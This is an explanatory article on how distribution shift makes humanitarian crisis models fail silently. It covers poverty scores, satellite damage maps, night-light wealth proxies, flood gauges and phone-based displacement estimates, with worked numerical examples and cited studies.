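# Distribution shift in crises: why models trained on historical data fail without visible errors

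## What crisis models do and what they assume

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can affect any predictive model, but it matters especially in wars, earthquakes, floods and epidemics, because governments and aid agencies now use such models to decide where help goes first, and because a disaster changes the buildings, people and records the models depend on. The maps and scores the models produce often still look normal after they have become wrong.

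Crisis models have four common uses in humanitarian work. Damage maps use satellite images of a disaster area to estimate the damage to each building, which helps organisations decide where to send search teams and shelter. Poverty scores rank households by likely poverty, based on their answers to a short survey, and help welfare programmes choose recipients. Displacement models use traces of people's movements, such as mobile phone records, to estimate how many people have left one area for another, and help agencies plan camps and supplies. Hunger and flood forecasts use data such as weather, prices and conflict reports to estimate each district's level of risk for the coming weeks or months, so that governments and relief agencies can act early.

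Much of this is now routine. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft damage-mapping platform which, with its predecessors, has supported 31 disaster responses since early 2023. In April 2026, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) released a new version of its HungerMap Live platform, with AI-assisted forecasts for 16 countries already in severe hunger. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) reports that a model in Bangladesh flagged districts where rainfall had begun to resemble the run-up to past floods, and that planning talks sometimes took place several days earlier as a result. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company that works on such projects. For displacement, *How AI learns and what it misses* (Haas, 2025) lists phone companies' call records and location-tagged social media posts among the conflict-zone data on which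 humanitarian systems may train.

### Learning from labelled cases

These models learn from past cases with recorded inputs, called features, and a recorded true outcome, called the label. Training searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few mistakes as possible on those cases. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) simulates this process for cash transfers in Ethiopia, using 4,694 households from a 2015 survey. The features are answers to a poverty scorecard, and the label is the household's measured consumption. The trained model ranks households using only their scorecard answers, and those ranked poorest qualify until the programme reaches its capacity.

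The scorecard uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to measure. For example, an interviewer can note the material of a roof in seconds, while working out what a family consumes takes a long interview.

Labels vary in how close they come to the truth. The best label for a damaged building comes from an inspection on the ground, but Robinson and colleagues mostly check their maps against an analyst's reading of the imagery. For hunger, the label is usually a phase on a five-step scale from minimal food insecurity to famine. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues train on two sets of these labels in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026). One set comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification and its partner system Cadre Harmonisé (IPC/CH), where analysts reach a consensus on the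 evidence. The other comes from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), where experts build scenarios.

Write x for the features and y for the label, and let P(x, y) be the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of features and outcome. Let h(x) be the model's prediction and ℓ the loss, a number for how bad a given mistake is. The expected error is the average loss over all combinations:

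error = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(y, h(x))

Developers estimate this error by keeping some past cases out of training and counting the model's mistakes on them. The estimate applies to future cases only if they come from the same distribution P(x, y). Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call this the traditional assumption of supervised learning, and Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, note that conventional performance guarantees depend on it. If new cases follow a different distribution Q(x, y), the error is the same sum with Q in place of P, and developers may learn very little about it from a good score on the old cases.

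In a hypothetical programme with 1,000 households, 500 have thatch roofs, of which 350 are poor, and 500 have metal roofs, of which 50 are poor. A model that uses only roof type is most accurate when it classifies every thatched household as poor and every metal-roofed household as not poor. It misclassifies 150 thatched households and 50 metal-roofed ones, an error rate of 20%.

The same model can estimate the probability that a household is poor instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, with 70% for thatch roofs and 10% for metal ones. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies, so about one in ten households with a 10% score is poor. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gave every household here a 40% score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. A model can also be poorly calibrated without any distribution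 shift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the kinds of shift:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is how often each outcome occurs with a given input. P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs with a given outcome.

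Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays fixed. Suppose fighting closes the town and the programme moves to villages where 750 of 1,000 households have thatch. Thatched and metal-roofed households are each as likely to be poor as before. The error rises to 25% because more households now have the type of roof on which the model was least accurate.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. Suppose poor families arrive and better-off ones leave until 800 of the 1,000 households are poor, but the mix of roofs within each group stays the same. The model's error rate falls to 15%, but the number of poor households it misses doubles from 50 to 100.

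Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), here with P(x) fixed. No household moves or changes its roof, but a lockdown wipes out wages, leaving 90% of thatched households and 60% of metal-roofed ones poor. The model's error rate is now 35%.

| Situation | Thatch: poor / not | Metal: poor / not | Model calls poor | Poor households missed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 350 / 150 | 50 / 450 | 500 | 50 | 20% |
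| Covariate shift | 525 / 225 | 25 / 225 | 750 | 25 | 25% |
| Label shift | 700 / 50 | 100 / 150 | 750 | 100 | 15% |
| Concept shift | 450 / 50 | 300 / 200 | 500 | 300 | 35% |

The covariate and label rows have identical roofs, 750 thatch and 250 metal. An agency with only roof data could not tell them apart, though one population contains 550 poor households and the other 800. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Concept shift is even harder to detect from roof data, because the roofs in the last row are identical to those in the first. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which proposes a monitor for harmful shift, lists concept shift as undetectable without labels from the new setting.

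The three shifts also affect calibration to different degrees. After the covariate shift, the scores of 70% and 10% still match the true rates. After the label shift, the true rates for those scores are about 93% and 40%, and after the concept shift they are 90% and 60%. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects these errors, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It rises from 0.15 before the crisis to 0.31 after the lockdown.

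A shift does not always do harm. If the programme had moved to a district with 750 metal roofs, the error would have dropped to 15%. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) brings together 15 real prediction tasks with a measurable loss of accuracy between one population and another. Even among these tasks, the loss for a well-tuned model ranged from about 1 percentage point (predicting income in a different region) to 34 (predicting pupils' answers in different schools).

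Gardner and colleagues also say that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three kinds, and this is probably true of disasters. A flood can drive rural families into a town, impoverish those who stay and ruin the roofs of both. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives an exact form for the milder mixtures. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts multiplies each probability P(x, y) by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. In the table, such a mixture does not change the ratio of the odds of poverty under thatch to the odds under metal. That ratio, which can only be computed with labels, is 21 in each of the first three rows and 6 after the lockdown.

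Some crises also produce inputs that the training data never contained. If an earthquake leaves families living under tarpaulins, for example, many models will still return a score for them. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of concept shift fails in this case. The old data have no poverty rate for families under tarpaulins to compare with the new one, so the measured size of the shift is arbitrary.

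### Why a crisis is harder than gradual drift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that data distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. If households replace thatch roofs with metal ones over ten years, a poverty model gradually becomes less accurate. The agency can measure the decline with a new survey and retrain the model. In a crisis, it lacks the time and new labels it needs to do this.

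Change in a crisis is abrupt. In the hunger forecasts of Machefer and colleagues for Palestine, the contribution of conflict data to the predictions jumped by 79% in a single month, October 2023. Forecasts are usually judged against a persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last known one and so handles abrupt change worst. If 95 of 100 districts stay as they were, this baseline is right 95% of the time but misses all five that changed. A model can therefore score very well overall and still be no help when a crisis begins.

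For this reason, Machefer and colleagues ran a separate comparison on districts whose status had varied over time. With the IPC/CH labels, both of their leading models beat persistence on the full data and on the varying districts. With the FEWS NET labels, one of the two had a statistically clear advantage only in the varying districts, though that is where forecasts are useful. The test somewhat favours the models, because the persistence baseline predicts only yes or no and the Brier score favours graded probabilities. The main results concern whether a district is in crisis at all. Relief agencies would probably most like to foresee a district's slide into crisis or into a deeper one, but such slides were too rare in the data to predict well.

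Slow drift often involves one change to correct for, such as the change in roofs. A crisis changes several factors of P(x, y) at once, and correcting for one can leave the others untouched or make the estimate worse. An agency that saw thatch rise from 500 roofs to 750 and assumed covariate shift would estimate 550 poor households. If the cause was label shift, that estimate would be 250 too low.

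The labels, already scarce, then stop arriving. Low-income countries produce a full consumption survey only about once every seven years, according to the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* (2026). Hunger assessments are more frequent, but the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories in the main annual survey of food crises had no usable data, and that WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. FEWS NET was offline from January to June 2025 after the United States paused foreign aid. These gaps are due in good part to budget cuts and restrictions on collecting and sharing data, not only to danger on the ground. Whatever the cause, nobody can count a model's mistakes without the missing data.

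People often have to act on a crisis model's output before anyone can check it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the EU's Copernicus emergency mapping service delivers damage maps within a few hours. After the Maui wildfire of August 2023, Robinson and colleagues' laboratory had its first usable image of the town of Lahaina at 9 in the morning and delivered an assessment by 1 in the afternoon. That map later proved about 97% accurate, but the people who used it that afternoon had to act before they could know how accurate it was. A hunger forecast made nine months ahead can't be checked against the outcome until that time has passed.

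### Silent failure

When conventional software receives input it cannot handle, it often stops or raises a warning. Rabanser and colleagues write that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". A silent failure is a loss of accuracy with no error message and no output that looks wrong. In the toy example, the model selects the same 500 households after the lockdown as before, in a file of the same format, but 300 poor families are missing from it.

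Other problems are easier to handle because they are visible. A crash, for example from a missing column in a data file, stops the work and gets someone's attention. *When to Trust a PFN* leaves such engineering errors to a routine check before the model runs. An absurd output, such as a poverty rate of 130%, makes readers suspicious. A known uncertainty is a gap marked in the output. When Robinson and colleagues mapped Black River in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 building outlines, and the map labelled those buildings as unknown. The map was incomplete, but a planner could see from it where to send a surveyor.

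Some faults in the data supply are easy to see and others are not. If a rain gauge stops sending data, the record has a visible gap, but if a faulty gauge keeps sending zeros, the data look like a drought. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift in the data can come from a changed population or a broken pipeline, and an engineer can repair only the pipeline.

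A model can also fail silently without distribution shift. Robinson and colleagues report an outside check that compared their damage map of the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with the true condition of health facilities. The map correctly left 94% of undamaged facilities unflagged (its specificity), but it flagged only 43% of damaged ones (its sensitivity). More than half of the damaged clinics and hospitals therefore looked the same on the map as intact ones. Robinson and colleagues attribute this partly to their method of matching damage to buildings, which ignored rubble outside a building's outline.

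Whether such an error is caught depends on who reviews the output. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that deployed image classifiers accept confident predictions automatically and send only uncertain ones to a human reviewer, so no one reviews a mistake made with high confidence.

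## Damage: when buildings, power and sensors change

Physical destruction can mislead a model in two ways. Sometimes the scene is new, because the buildings, the hazard or the damage differ from those of past disasters. In other cases the disaster breaks the measuring system itself. A blackout darkens the night lights that some models use as a sign of wealth, and a flood can destroy the river gauge that should record it. (Phone networks fail too, which matters most for displacement estimates.)

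### Why damage looks different each time

The buildings in a disaster area are a mixture of damaged and undamaged ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, write the distribution of their images as

P(x) = π · P(x | damaged) + (1 − π) · P(x | undamaged)

where π is the damaged share. This share can differ enormously even between disasters of the same type. In January 2025, two large fires burned in Los Angeles County. In the areas that Wang and colleagues mapped, the Eaton fire damaged 14% of buildings and the Palisades fire 65%. If nothing else changed, this would be label shift. But fires, floods and earthquakes also leave different marks, and buildings vary from place to place, so the appearance of each group changes as well. The same kind of image can then go with "intact"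 in one disaster and "damaged" in another, which is concept shift.

The dataset in *BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 disasters between 2020 and 2024. It pairs an optical image from before each disaster with a radar image from after it, since radar works at night and through cloud and smoke. The strength of the radar echo from destroyed buildings differed markedly between disasters of the same type, perhaps because of building materials, street layout or the angle of the satellite. It differed even more between types of disaster.

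A model can also learn a cue that works for only one hazard. Chen, Song and colleagues examined a model's response to the 2021 eruption near Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and found that the signal for "destroyed" in the radar image was strongest over the lava. That cue is sensible near a volcano but doesn't help after an earthquake. The models they tested missed most of the large-scale collapses in the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula.

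*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* argues against trying to avoid the problem by learning what normal buildings look like and flagging anything unusual, because a disaster changes the appearance of the whole area and damaged buildings can outnumber intact ones, as they did in the Palisades fire.

### The BRIGHT Challenge

The best evidence on how much accuracy a model loses in a new disaster comes from an open contest in spring 2026. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. Teams had to outline every building in a scene and label it intact, damaged or destroyed, using an optical image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it.

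Participants had about 245,000 labelled buildings for training and validation, drawn from BRIGHT's 14 disasters, which include earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires, eruptions, explosions and armed conflict. During the development phase, a public leaderboard scored their models on 32,840 held-out buildings from the same disasters. The final phase used 13,384 buildings from a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, two 2025 disasters absent from the earlier data. The organisers counted 157 participants, and 46 teams entered the final phase.

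The score was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. For each damage class, the scoring software sorts a model's proposed buildings by the model's confidence. A proposal is correct if its outline overlaps enough with a real building of that class. Overlap is the intersection over union, which is the area the two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Going down the list, the software tracks precision (the share of proposals so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real buildings found so far), then averages precision over all levels of recall.

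Suppose a scene has two destroyed buildings and a model outputs three, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 100% for the first half of recall and 67% for the second, so the average precision is about 0.83. The software repeats this calculation for overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results over the thresholds and the three classes. A high score therefore requires very exact outlines, and an mAP of 0.18 does not mean that 18% of buildings are right.

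The best holdout score was 0.513, from a team called swift. The best score on the two unseen disasters was 0.182, from a different team, and swift's score fell to 0.069. Every team with a ranked score in both phases did worse on the unseen disasters, and the leaders of the development phase lost 70% to 86% of their score. The order of the teams also changed, so the holdout was a poor guide even to which model an agency should choose. The Spearman rank correlation between the two phases was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values around 0 mean unrelated ones.

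| Model | Familiar disasters (mAP) | Unseen disasters (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Holdout winner (swift) | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Runner-up's own check | 0.267 | 0.148 |

The score of 0.182 is almost nine times the baseline's, so the winning teams did learn something that carries over. But this total includes poor scores on the California fire, which destroyed 65% of the buildings in the test scenes. Only the winner scored above 0.1 there, and the other leading teams did adequately only in Jamaica.

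Two disasters are a small sample, and Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that these two also differ from the training data in sensor, season and geography. Some of the drop may therefore come from new imaging conditions, although an agency would often face those too. The score also depends on the mix of damage in the test. In the runner-up's own tests on familiar disasters, "damaged" was by far the hardest class, with an average precision of 0.038 against 0.409 for "destroyed". On the unseen disasters, "damaged" was the easiest class for every leading team, at roughly 0.24 to 0.34, probably in large part because more than half the buildings in the Jamaican scenes were in that class.

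The contest was easier than real work in one respect, because the organisers supplied images that they had already aligned with each other. After a real disaster, someone has to align the images under time pressure, and an error of a few metres can be as large as a small building.

### Random splits and event holdouts

The development score gave no warning because it came from a random split, which puts some images from each disaster into training and others into the test. Both sets then share sensors, building styles and types of damage, so a model scores better by learning features specific to those disasters. The test estimates the error under the old distribution, P(x, y), but the agency needs the error under the new one, Q(x, y). An event holdout gives a closer estimate by keeping every image of at least one disaster out of training.

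The leaderboard probably made things worse, because each team could submit up to 20 times a day against the same holdout, and some teams will have kept changes that happened to suit those images.

The runner-up ran its own event holdout before the final. Its mAP was 0.267 on a standard split and 0.148 when whole disasters were left out of training. The team scored 0.181 in the final. The event holdout took little effort and gave a considerably closer estimate of that score than the standard split did, though this is only one team, and the disasters in its check were not those in the final.

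Published accuracy figures often don't include a test on disasters left out of training. Chen, Song and colleagues split the images from each of their 14 disasters into training, validation and test sets. ChangeMamba, one of the strongest models, then had a mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how closely the predicted area of each class overlaps the true area, of 51.4% averaged across disasters. When they instead left one disaster at a time out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 39.4%.

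They also found that leaving a disaster out makes it hard to choose which version of a model to keep. Training produces many successive versions, and developers normally keep the one that does best on validation images. If those images come from old disasters, that version can perform much worse on the new disaster than the best one would. Developers can measure this loss by holding out a past event, but they still can't tell which version will work best for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

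### Adapting a model to a new disaster

A small amount of labelling after the disaster can recover part of the loss. Chen, Song and colleagues gave each model one labelled image pair from the new disaster for training and one for choosing between versions. ChangeMamba's average rose from 39.4% to 43.2%, which closed roughly a third of the gap to its score on the standard split. But the gain was under 1.6 percentage points in 8 of the 14 disasters and almost 15 in one.

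Wang and colleagues report a much larger recovery in the Los Angeles fires. Without adaptation, a model trained on past disasters was 85.7% accurate on the Eaton fire, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for damaged buildings, was only 0.5%. The fire damaged 3,752 of 26,280 buildings, so a map that marked every building as undamaged would also have been 85.7% accurate. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure could have thought the model worked fairly well.

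The PANDA method needed 50 labelled damaged buildings and 2,000 unlabelled ones from each fire. It keeps the old damage classifier fixed and retrains the part of the network that turns an image into features. A second classifier assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled buildings, and the old classifier's training signal includes only the ones that pass a confidence threshold. The F1 score rose to 93.3% for the Eaton fire and from 0.1% to 83.5% for the Palisades fire, where it reached 92.3% with 400 labels.

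The method's contribution to this gain is less clear. Ordinary training on 50 damaged and 50 undamaged buildings reached 84.1% and 81.2%, so for the Palisades fire most of the gain came from having local labels. Both fires also burned in the same county, and the model used optical images, which makes this an easier case than mapping earthquake damage from radar images. The reference labels were damage maps from Microsoft's laboratory that experts had reviewed and corrected.

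Adaptation without any labels is riskier. The five methods that Chen, Song and colleagues tried changed the average mIoU by between −2.4 and +0.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found larger changes in both directions. On a California wildfire in an older dataset, one method cut the F1 score from 41.3% to 24.3%, while another raised it to 85.4%. An agency with no labels could not tell whether a method had improved its model or made it worse.

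The winner of the BRIGHT Challenge also adapted its model without labels from the new disasters. The system classified the type of disaster, then adjusted its thresholds. In a wildfire, for example, it needed less evidence to call a building destroyed. It then retrained on its most confident predictions for the new images. Together with merging several models, this raised the score from 0.110 to 0.182. Chen, Huang and colleagues recommend such methods for real deployments, but warn that a model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its errors. The contest did not measure how often that happens.

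Changing a model's design can improve its performance on a new disaster before any images of that disaster are available, but not reliably. Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026), in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, trained a model on xBD, a large older dataset of optical images, and tested it on three disasters outside that dataset. Giving more weight to hard cases and filtering out background raised the overall score on the 2022 Pakistan floods from 29.6 to 56.6 out of 100. The same changes raised the score by only 1.9 points on the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and lowered it by 1.4 on Hurricane Ida.

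In the Turkish case, the unmodified model scored 84 out of 100 for locating buildings but 0.02 for grading their damage. The grading score is a harmonic mean over four classes, so a near-zero score for one class, here minor damage, pulls the whole figure down. Even so, the score for destroyed buildings alone was only 18. A user would have seen a map with most buildings in the right place and no sign that the damage grades were unreliable.

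### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have seen a far wider range of images, but the evidence so far does not show that they cope better. In *GeBDA*, Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4 to list each building's coordinates and damage grade as text. Its damage score on xBD's optical images was 72.5, close to ChangeMamba's 73.6, but on BRIGHT's radar images it was 51.6, against ChangeMamba's 73.4. They attribute the gap to the part of the model that processes images, which had learned from ordinary colour pictures and which they left unchanged.

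Both of these tests used disasters that also appear in the training data, so they show little about how well the model transfers to new disasters. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a proper test to future work. They applied the model to the August 2023 Maui wildfires and found good visual agreement with the official damage assessment, but they give no score. Their second image was taken in November, so the test avoided the smoke and time pressure of the first days. BRIGHT includes the Maui fire, so the disaster was new only to a version of the model not trained on BRIGHT.

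Wang and colleagues tested transfer more directly with RemoteCLIP, a vision-language model for satellite images. Even after further training on past disasters, the model did not perform adequately on new ones until they added PANDA and its local labels. Larger models may well do better, but so far broader training has not removed the need for data from the disaster itself.

### Night lights in a blackout

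In all of these cases the satellite recorded the scene correctly but the model misjudged it. Night lights can fail for a different reason, because their relationship to what they are used to measure depends on a working power grid.

*Poverty Mapping*, a 2026 review, describes night light as a widely accepted proxy for economic activity. A common approach estimates an elasticity, β, meaning that light rises by about β% when income rises by 1%. Reversing this relation gives an estimate of income from light. If the elasticity is 1, a district that gives off a fifth of its usual light would appear to have lost 80% of its income.

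By late June 2026, Ukrainian strikes on the power grid had cut night-time illumination in Russian-annexed Crimea to a fifth of its usual level, according to Meduza's *Satellite images reveal Crimea’s deepening energy crisis* (2026). The strikes left residents without electricity, water or communications, but a model that estimates wealth from night-time light would treat the dimming as a loss of income. It could give a well-off neighbourhood with no electricity the same score as a poor one that had always been that dim. This is concept shift, and technical checks on the satellite would find no fault.

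Averaging over a few months might smooth out a short outage, but not a long one. The Payne Institute's *Prolonged Dimming of Ukrainian Urban Illumination* tracked the light of 47 Ukrainian cities every night from March 2012 to October 2023. City lights usually recover quickly after an earthquake or hurricane. In Ukraine they dimmed abruptly at the start of the full-scale invasion and stayed dim, with only a partial recovery in some cities. A correction based on earlier disasters would have greatly underestimated how long the dimming lasted.

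Some of the dimming reflects lost output. bne IntelliNews' *Ukrainian economy is shutting down as Putin turns the lights off* (2026) reports that strikes in January 2026 crippled industry as well as darkening cities. But a dark district could still have had open shops. After one wave of strikes in December 2022, 60% of Kyiv's residents had no power that evening, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite imagery reveals how weak Kyiv city lights has become* (2022). *Ukraine Goes Dark*, an article archived by News Sniffer, describes how officials also cut the power deliberately that winter to balance supply, and how businesses in Kyiv relied on portable generators.

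*Tracking electricity losses and their perceived causes using nighttime light* (2023) uses the same signal to study power losses. This is reasonable, but a single brightness figure cannot separate the grid's share of a drop from the economy's. Night lights seem to track the economy better over longer periods and larger areas. In Ukraine, they remained strongly correlated with official GDP at national level between 2014 and 2024.

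The local estimates are the hardest to check. FREE Policy Briefs' *And the Lights Went Out* used night lights to assess the economy of war-affected eastern Ukraine because official statistics were missing or unreliable. This is a sensible choice when nothing better is available, but it leaves little to compare the result with.

### When a flood destroys the gauge

A river gauge can fail more simply, when the flood itself damages it. In July 2021 the Ahr, a river in western Germany, rose to between seven and ten metres, its highest level since records began, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*. The gauge at Altenahr broke down at 5.05 metres. Its last reading was correct and well above the previous record of 3.71 metres, set in 2016, but it did not record the peak. A guide from KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compares successive forecasts with the "measured"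 maximum at Altenahr, using quotation marks because hydrologists had to reconstruct the figure afterwards.

The loss first affects forecasting during the flood, when a model that uses the latest river level no longer receives one. If the software fills the gap with the last reading, as some data systems do, the river appears to have stopped rising at 5.05 metres.

Losing a gauge also affects later models trained on its record. The gauge's last reading corresponds to a flow of 332 cubic metres per second, while later estimates put the peak at about 1,120, so the raw record would show the Ahr flood at less than a third of its estimated peak. Mohr, Ehret and colleagues put the total damage from that month's floods in central Europe at €32 billion. Reconstruction can correct the record, but it takes time and adds uncertainty. Flood models perform poorly on extreme floods even when every gauge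 works, and the extreme floods they most need in their training data are also the most likely to destroy gauges.

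## Displacement: when the population is no longer the same

A disaster can replace many of a city's residents while changing its total population only a little. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, and by the following summer the capital, San Juan, had lost 19% of its pre-storm residents, but its total population was 7% higher than before because people had moved in from elsewhere on the island. These figures come from the locations of Facebook users, and they imply that about one resident in four was new. Anyone who checked only the total would have seen little reason to doubt a model trained on the old residents.

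When the headcount changes, an old population count distorts every rate that uses it as a denominator. Suppose 45 people in a town of 100,000 catch cholera after half the residents have fled. A health ministry that still divides by 100,000 will report 45 cases per 100,000 people, when the true rate is 90. Often the most recent figure officials have is a projection from the last census, which assumes that the population stays constant or changes steadily. In Puerto Rico, the US Census Bureau suspended its monthly household survey from October to December 2017, just after the population had dropped sharply. Uncertainty about the headcount made it harder to estimate how many people the hurricane had killed.

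The people who stay also differ from those who leave. As in the earlier example of label shift, if mainly better-off families flee, a poverty model's scores become too low for the households that remain, even though none of them has lost income. Real departures also depend on age, health and distance from the danger, so the shift is rarely as simple as in that example. Household surveys after Maria suggested that younger people left more often, and small municipalities lost a larger share of their residents than big ones.

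### From phone signals to a number of people

Phone records offer a fast way to count people who have moved. *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* (Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues, 2011) used them to estimate who had left their home area after the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and where they had gone. A commentary on the work, *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to Natural Disasters?*, says the records covered 2.8 million phones and gave figures much closer to a later survey than the ad hoc estimates used during the crisis were. The team did the earthquake analysis after the event, but in the cholera outbreak that followed, they produced results within 12 hours of receiving the data.

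The method has four steps. First, the phone company replaces each number with a code and lists which towers the phone connected to and when. Analysts reduce this to one location per phone per day, usually a city or municipality, because a tower gives only a rough position. Second, they assign each phone a home, the place where it appeared most often over several weeks before the disaster. Third, they compare each phone's location on each day after the disaster with its home, and count phones found elsewhere as displaced. Fourth, they scale up from phones to people. If 30,000 phones normally appear in a town of 100,000, each phone represents about 3.3 residents.

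A cruder version skips the third step and only counts the phones still active in the town. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 residents leave, phone owners and others in equal proportion, so 27,000 phones remain. If damage to towers and power cuts off half of those, the network records only 13,500. Scaling up gives an estimate of 45,000 residents still in town and 55,000 displaced, five and a half times the true number. The outage accounts for 45,000 of the 55,000, yet the estimate would look quite believable after a serious disaster.

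### Reporting silent phones separately

Tracking each phone avoids part of this error, because analysts can then tell a silent phone from one that has moved to another town. In the example, 3,000 of the 30,000 phones (10%) appear elsewhere and 13,500 (45%) are silent. The share of residents displaced could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the silent phones' owners has left, to 55%, if all of them have, and the data cannot narrow this range.

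In *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data*, Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo (2026) build such a range into a framework they developed for DISHA, a UN-led data initiative. They applied it to Aparri, a coastal municipality in the Philippines, after Super Typhoon Nando made landfall on 22 September 2025. Globe Telecom supplied one location per subscriber per day. On the day of landfall, 6.7% of subscribers with a home in Aparri were displaced and another 12.3% were missing from the data, so the true share displaced was between 6.7% and 19.0%. On 28 September, the range was 9.2% to 31.0%.

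The framework also gives a second, much narrower interval for 22 September, from 5.8% to 7.6%. It reflects only how much daily subscriber counts normally fluctuate, doubled to allow for the disaster. Idzalika and colleagues describe the doubling as provisional. A planner who saw this interval without the missing share could easily be overconfident. The missing share is hard to interpret. It was the same on the day after landfall and had risen to 16.4% two weeks later, which suggests that storm damage explains only part of it.

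The framework's main innovation is how it treats commuters. Under the usual rule, someone who lives in one city and works in another looks displaced every weekday. Idzalika and colleagues identify such people by comparing their weekend and weekday locations before the disaster, then accept either city as normal on a weekday. This lowered weekday estimates by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, but nobody has checked this exemption against people's true movements. The exemption ends on Saturday, so a commuter who stays in the city of work is then counted as displaced. The estimate rose from 6.4% on Friday 26 September to 9.4% on Saturday and fell back to 6.9% on Monday, while the estimate without the exemption barely changed. Someone reading the daily figures could mistake the weekend rise for evacuations.

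Phone-based estimates of displacement still contain several errors. They do not count a family that moves to a school gym in the same municipality. On 24 September the Philippine welfare department reported that 15.5% of Aparri's population had evacuated, while the phone-based estimate was 6.5%. Evacuees who stayed within the municipality probably account for much of the difference. The estimates also miss commuters who flee to the city where they usually work. The factor used to scale phone counts up to the whole population also drifts as towers, phone ownership and commuting change.

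Phone owners also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than other people, and the data for Aparri came from a single company's customers. *Bias estimates for mobile phone data (MPD)-derived mobility statistics* (Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre, 2025) used surveys in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Ghana and found that phone users move more on average than non-users. If phone users in the example town were twice as likely to leave as everyone else, the phone data would give an estimate of about 15,400 departures instead of 10,000, even with every tower working. The study measured mobility in general, though, and the gap could be smaller or larger when everyone has to flee.

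### Scaling to a national total

Iradukunda, Rowe and Pietrostefani (2025), in *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine*, corrected for silent devices differently. They bought location data that phone apps had collected from 25 million devices between January and August 2022. About 17 million had a recorded location before the full-scale Russian invasion in late February and 13 million had one afterwards, but only 6 million had both. Following individual devices would have discarded most of the sample, so the main estimate compares counts of active devices instead.

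For each area, Iradukunda and colleagues divide the usual number of devices before the invasion by the population, which gives a penetration rate, ψ. They assume that ψ stays constant, so devices now divided by ψ gives a first estimate of the people now present. They then multiply every area's estimate by the same factor:

θ = (pre-war population − net departures abroad) / (sum of the first estimates)

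The departure figures come from border counts by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The factor makes the local estimates add up to the number of people who should still be in the country.

This correction works if phones stop reporting at the same rate everywhere. Suppose the country consists of the example town and a second town of 100,000, to which the 10,000 people have fled. If outages cut off half the phones in both towns, the first estimates are 45,000 and 55,000, θ is 2, and the corrected figures of 90,000 and 110,000 are right. If the outage affects only the first town, the first estimates are 45,000 and 110,000, θ is about 1.29, and the corrected figures are 58,000 and 142,000. The total is still right, but about 42,000 people seem to have moved instead of 10,000, and the second town would prepare for more than four times the actual number of arrivals. In a war, outages are likely to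 be worst near the fighting, where this error does the most harm.

The pre-war population comes from modelled estimates for 2020, which were already two years old when the invasion began. If an area's baseline is 10% too high, its estimated departures are also about 10% too high before the national correction.

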